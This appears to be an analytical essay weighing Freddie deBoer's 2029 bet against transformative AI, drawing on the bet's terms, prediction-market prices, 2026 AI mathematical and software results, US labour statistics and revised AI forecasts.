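It is unclear how often small occupations have halved in three years. One trader guessed that it had happened several times in periods that nobody would call disrupted, but gave no figures. Even a very low rate would matter. If each group or occupation independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of halving, the chance of at least one halving would be about 2% with 23 groups and 58% with 867 occupations, so deBoer would probably lose a bet that covered all 867.

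He could even lose because of a change in how jobs are classified. Another trader noted that the BLS had expected healthcare support jobs to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, but they grew by 88%. Much of the difference came from a 2018 revision that moved personal care aides into the group. The government plans another revision for 2028. If it moves enough workers out of a category, that category could halve in the statistics without anyone losing a job.

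### Settling up

Some of the numbers needed to decide the bet won't have been published by 14 February 2029. The BLS usually publishes its detailed count of jobs by occupation each spring, for the previous May. The Census Bureau publishes household income and its Gini coefficient in September, so the newest figures on settlement day will be for 2027. DeBoer also doesn't name a data source for the shares of income and wealth going to the very rich, and economists' estimates of those shares differ widely.

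A later bet avoids most of these problems. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and four others, including MacAskill, agreed to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They also name a single official data series, specify which release decides a close result, and provide for a neutral arbiter.

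They also used odds to handle their disagreement. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, so that side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks explosive growth is more than 20% likely. DeBoer and Alexander could have done the same. Alexander's estimate of 6% to 25% was too low for an even bet over three years, but he might have had reason to accept at odds of ten to one.

DeBoer's GDP condition alone could miss the kind of boom that MacAskill is betting on. If output grew by 15% in one year and 8% in each of the other two, it would end up 34% higher, just inside the limit. But productivity would almost certainly have grown by more than 8% in the boom year, so deBoer would lose on the productivity condition.

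The economist Bryan Caplan describes a much longer bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Caplan pays Karnofsky, a philanthropist who expects AI to transform the world, if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. The payment would be $5,000. Otherwise, Caplan receives $1,000.

### What the traders thought

On 18 February 2026, traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 60% chance of meeting all seventeen conditions, and by 23 February the chance was 61%. In April, most of the individual conditions had probabilities between 85% and 92%.

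DeBoer wins only if all seventeen conditions hold, so his chance of winning can't be higher than that of the least likely one, the job-category condition, at 71%. If the conditions were independent, his chance would be the product of all the probabilities in the table, about 8%. They clearly aren't independent, since a slump that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably hit share prices and office jobs too.

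The traders' estimate of 61% was much closer to the ceiling than to 8%. It left a 39% chance that deBoer would lose. The job-category condition alone accounts for 29 of those 39 points, and the other 10 cover cases in which that condition holds but another fails.

These prices are only a rough guide. An 8% chance that real pay in computing jobs falls by more than 60% in three years seems far too high, and one trader gave nearly every condition at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. But correcting such a price ties up a trader's play money until 2029 for a small profit. Manifold's prices for jobs, productivity and GDP were the same on 8 March as on 19 April, which suggests that few people were trying to correct them. A trading bot that another user identified as Claude Opus 4.6 estimated deBoer's overall chance at 85% to 90%.

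Alexander runs his own Manifold market on the milder question of whether, by 2028, there will be a visible break in the trend of US GDP, unemployment or productivity that most economists attribute directly to AI. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* showed it at 42% on 10 June 2026. A visible break is far easier to reach than any of deBoer's economy-wide limits, yet traders thought it about as likely as his losing the bet. If both prices are roughly right, much of deBoer's risk comes from outcomes that don't require AI to transform the whole economy, most obviously a small occupation losing half its jobs.

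Leaving aside the job-category problem, the economist Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, almost the same as the market did. But he also expected many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six or eight years. If so, deBoer could collect his $5,000 in 2029 and still be wrong about AI.

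## How do deBoer's claims stand in December 2026?

Nearly ten months after deBoer offered the bet, the economy looks much as he expected, and unemployment is lower than it was then. His claim about daily life is also holding up, though less securely. But AI models now do things he had dismissed. Nobody can yet check his claim about how people will look back on the 2020s.

### What AI can do

In the 2024 essay that introduced his principle, deBoer dismissed the AI systems of the time as tools mainly for writing "B- essays" and designing fantasy-football logos. He was mocking how people used the models and claimed little about what they could do. In 2025 he went further, calling their abilities "remarkably limited" and denying that they reason at all. Three results from the second half of 2026 bear on the 2025 claims.

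On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" and reach infinite speed. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents turned a method into a finished proof in under four days.

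On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of that space) must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs one that doesn't. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

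The third result is in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. This goes far beyond the editing and tidying that deBoer had imagined for coding assistants in 2025, though he had already softened that view before Sumner's project.

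These results bear less clearly on deBoer's claim that language models don't reason. He tried to protect it from this kind of evidence, writing that "it doesn't matter what LLMs can do" because the claim describes how they work. But in the same paragraph he said ChatGPT lost at chess to a 1970s games console because it can't reason. If that loss is evidence against reasoning, then solving a Millennium Prize problem must be evidence for it. He could reserve "reason" for conscious thought, which no mathematical proof by a model would establish, but his claim would then have no implications for what the models can achieve or whose work they can do.

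DeBoer's complaint that the models sometimes invent facts has held up better. Mathematicians and programmers haven't solved the problem, but they have worked around it by checking the models' output automatically. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, and engineers can run the same tests on a rewritten program as on the original. A model can therefore make many mistakes along the way and still produce something reliable. Medical diagnoses and legal strategies can't be checked this way, so his objection still applies to much professional work.

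In 2024 deBoer also wrote that Google DeepMind's drug-discovery software was "not agentic/choice-making". Nothing that language models have done since makes him wrong about that software. But he used the example to argue that the old idea of a self-directed machine had shrunk to "a computer doing complicated stuff". That is a poor description of agents that can work on a proof for 88 hours or rebuild a large program under one person's supervision.

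None of the three results affects deBoer's argument that bits are easy and atoms are hard, since proofs and programs are all bits. Engineers already design aircraft with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and the new proof won't change how they do it.

### The economy

*The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reported 4.3% unemployment for January 2026, the last figure published before deBoer made his offer. Unemployment had fallen to 4.0% by November. The table compares the latest figures with the wager's limits for four of the seventeen conditions.

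| Indicator | Latest figure | DeBoer's limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0% (November 2026) | At most 18% | 14 points |
| Labour force participation, ages 25 to 54 | Above 80.7% (November 2026) | At least 68% | More than 12 points |
| Inflation | 3.7% over about a year | Average of -2% to 18% a year | 14 points below the ceiling |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.7% (2025) | At most 8% in any year | 5 points |

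The participation figure is a minimum because participation includes people looking for work as well as those with jobs. The economist Guy Berger reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that 80.7% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs. Participation in this age group averaged about 83.5% over the year to November 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *U.S. Workforce Recovery Analysis*.

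These margins are very large. About 7 million Americans were unemployed in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and that number would have to rise to nearly 31 million for the unemployment rate to reach 18%. If inflation ends the wager's first year near its present rate, it would have to average about 25% in each of the next two years.

Productivity is the closest of the four to its limit. It grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. According to TBPN Digest's account of his February interview, deBoer was cautious about that number, which is reasonable for a single year. But even if growth continued at that rate, productivity would stay within his 20% limit. Three years at 2.7% would raise it by about 8%, and three years at double that rate would raise it by 17%. GDP would also stay well within its limit. If productivity keeps growing at 2.7%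 a year and employment keeps growing by about 58,000 jobs a month, its recent pace, output will grow by roughly 3% a year, or about 10% over the life of the bet, against a ceiling of 35%.

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it could stay low even if AI had pushed people out of their jobs. The November figures seem at first to show this. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labour force had apparently shrunk by a million in a year. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that unemployment had fallen for what economists call the wrong reason.

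Berger gives a convincing reason to doubt that. Each January the statisticians adopt new population estimates but leave the earlier months unrevised, which can create a false drop. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year. That is still slow, and Berger argues that with so few new workers arriving, an occasional month of falling employment is normal even in a healthy job market. The high share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work also makes it unlikely that large numbers of people have left the labour force unnoticed.

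So far, the people who predicted mass unemployment have done worse than deBoer. In May 2025, Amodei forecast 10–20% unemployment within one to five years. More than eighteen months later, the rate is far below that range, though his forecast runs until 2030. In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*).

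### The missing office jobs

The best evidence against deBoer on jobs comes from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. They found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reported that the researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs. They name AI only as a possible cause.

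That caution is justified, because the method measures a gap but can't identify its cause, and the size of the gap depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did before 2020. The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. April 2023 was five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have handed much office work to a model. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree fit that date better, although AI may well have kept hiring low since then.

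In the February interview, deBoer said that companies like to blame AI for job cuts because it sounds better than admitting to bloat or bad planning. This is a good reason to distrust press releases about layoffs. It applies less to jobs that were never advertised, because a company that stops recruiting graduates makes no announcement in which it could blame AI.

The shortfall is also too small to decide the wager. If all 1.5 million missing jobs represented extra unemployed people, the unemployment rate would be about 4.9%. A separate condition requires professional and business services to lose 35% of their jobs, or nearly 8 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employment in the sector was still trending up in June. But the sector also includes security guards, cleaners and temporary staff, so it can grow while office work shrinks. DeBoer expects AI to eliminate some jobs,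 and a shortfall of 1.5 million, even if AI caused all of it, is compatible with what he has said about the whole economy.

His account of the AI business has fared worse. In 2025 he sketched a bust in which revenue lagged far behind investment. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Customers are plainly paying, though revenue isn't profit and the investment could still prove excessive. AI investment has also begun to reach the physical economy. Rainey credits it with helping American manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs in November.

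DeBoer's strongest historical argument for a normal economy is that the internet and the smartphone changed culture profoundly, yet US productivity and GDP are growing at almost the same rate as in the mid-1990s. This comparison leaves out the rise in between. Productivity growth increased sharply from about 1995 to 2004 as businesses adopted computers and the internet, then fell back. AI could produce a similar decade, which would make people noticeably richer while staying within all of his limits. His example also creates a problem for his wider argument, because if the internet could change culture profoundly while growth stayed ordinary, then ordinary growth in 2026 can't show that AI isn't changing daily life.

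### Daily life

In his household test, deBoer considers what a time traveller would notice. Someone who left an American home in November 2022 and came back today would find the same toilet, refrigerator and wiring, and probably the same car. AI has changed none of the things he used to compare 1910, 1960 and 2010. He also asks whether readers could tell a film shot in 2015 from one shot in 2025 without a close-up of a phone, a laptop or a car, and most people probably couldn't.

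But four years is a very short time for a test that he designed around half-centuries. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and four years later Americans still had only about one car for every hundred people. Someone who stepped outside in 1912 would not have seen a transformed landscape, and deBoer himself gives the car a quarter of a century to produce one. AI has spread much faster. More than a billion people now use it, about one in eight people alive, though many of them only ask it questions they would once have typed into a search engine. DeBoer predicted this kind of use in 2025 and argued that "typing in a search and getting back information" is hardly a revolution.

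Personal agents are a more serious challenge to him, because they do things for people instead of just answering questions. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is under 3% of the two countries' population, and people who set up an account don't necessarily rely on the agent.

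In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer listed the small miseries he thinks AI enthusiasts want to escape. An agent with access to someone's accounts could plausibly take on some of them, such as remembering to cancel a streaming service, unsubscribing from emails and trying to get concert tickets. It could do nothing about others, such as commuting through traffic or drinking gritty coffee, and deBoer is still right that somebody has to take out the trash. If agents become common and dependable, they will remove some everyday paperwork but leave the physical chores, as his distinction between bits and atoms would suggest.

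The strongest case that AI has already changed life rests on its effects on particular groups. Teachers told deBoer that they kept finding ChatGPT's work in their students' essays, sometimes because it had invented the sources. He used this to show that the models are unreliable, but it also shows that students use them to do their homework. Even a model that could write only B- essays would undermine a school system that assigns take-home essays. Programmers increasingly supervise AI as it writes code they would once have written themselves. If AI explains even part of the Burning Glass shortfall, it has kept some graduates from getting a first office job.

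DeBoer's description of an ordinary day is still accurate for most people, who sleep, commute, cook, look after children and see friends much as they did in 2022. Nurses, builders and bus drivers may use a chatbot in the evening, but they spend their shifts with patients, materials and traffic. The groups whose routines have changed most all work with text or code, and deBoer has never denied that AI would affect some people's work.

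DeBoer's argument is weaker when he appeals to how life feels. In 2025 he told readers that their own experience showed ChatGPT wasn't "that big of a deal". But in his 2024 reply to Alexander, he had argued that people adapt so quickly that remarkable technology soon seems boring. If so, the feeling that little has changed is weak evidence that little has. People's behavior is better evidence, and by that standard his forecast that life in 2035 will be "more or less the same" looks right so far for most people, with nine years left.

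### How forecasts have moved

The earliest date deBoer gave for looking back on the 2020s is 2049, so only forecasts are available for now, and several have shifted away from his view.

The largest shift came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

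A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a much slower pace. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, because AI could replace researchers at an AI company long before it could outdo the best people in every office job. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results.

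Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened, which helps in deciding how much weight to give each side. He found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

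This is a good reason to distrust the panel's late dates, but it doesn't show that the AI Futures Project is right. The FrontierMath score and the revenue figures measure the models' capability and commercial success. DeBoer's main argument is that neither will change ordinary life much, and the unemployment record supports him so far. Many forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2026, but the mass job losses that Amodei and others warned of have not yet happened.

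DeBoer puts little weight on forecasts. In the February interview he recalled a geneticist who visited his school in 1998 and predicted that, because of the Human Genome Project, nobody would work as a doctor a decade later. He asked AI's promoters for "more showing and less predicting", and added that if real AGI arrived, its effects would be so profound that nobody would need to argue about it. He said this before the Navier–Stokes proof, the Bun rewrite and the launch of Dots. The proof counts as showing, but it isn't yet the kind he asked for in 2025, which a person could see by walking outside.
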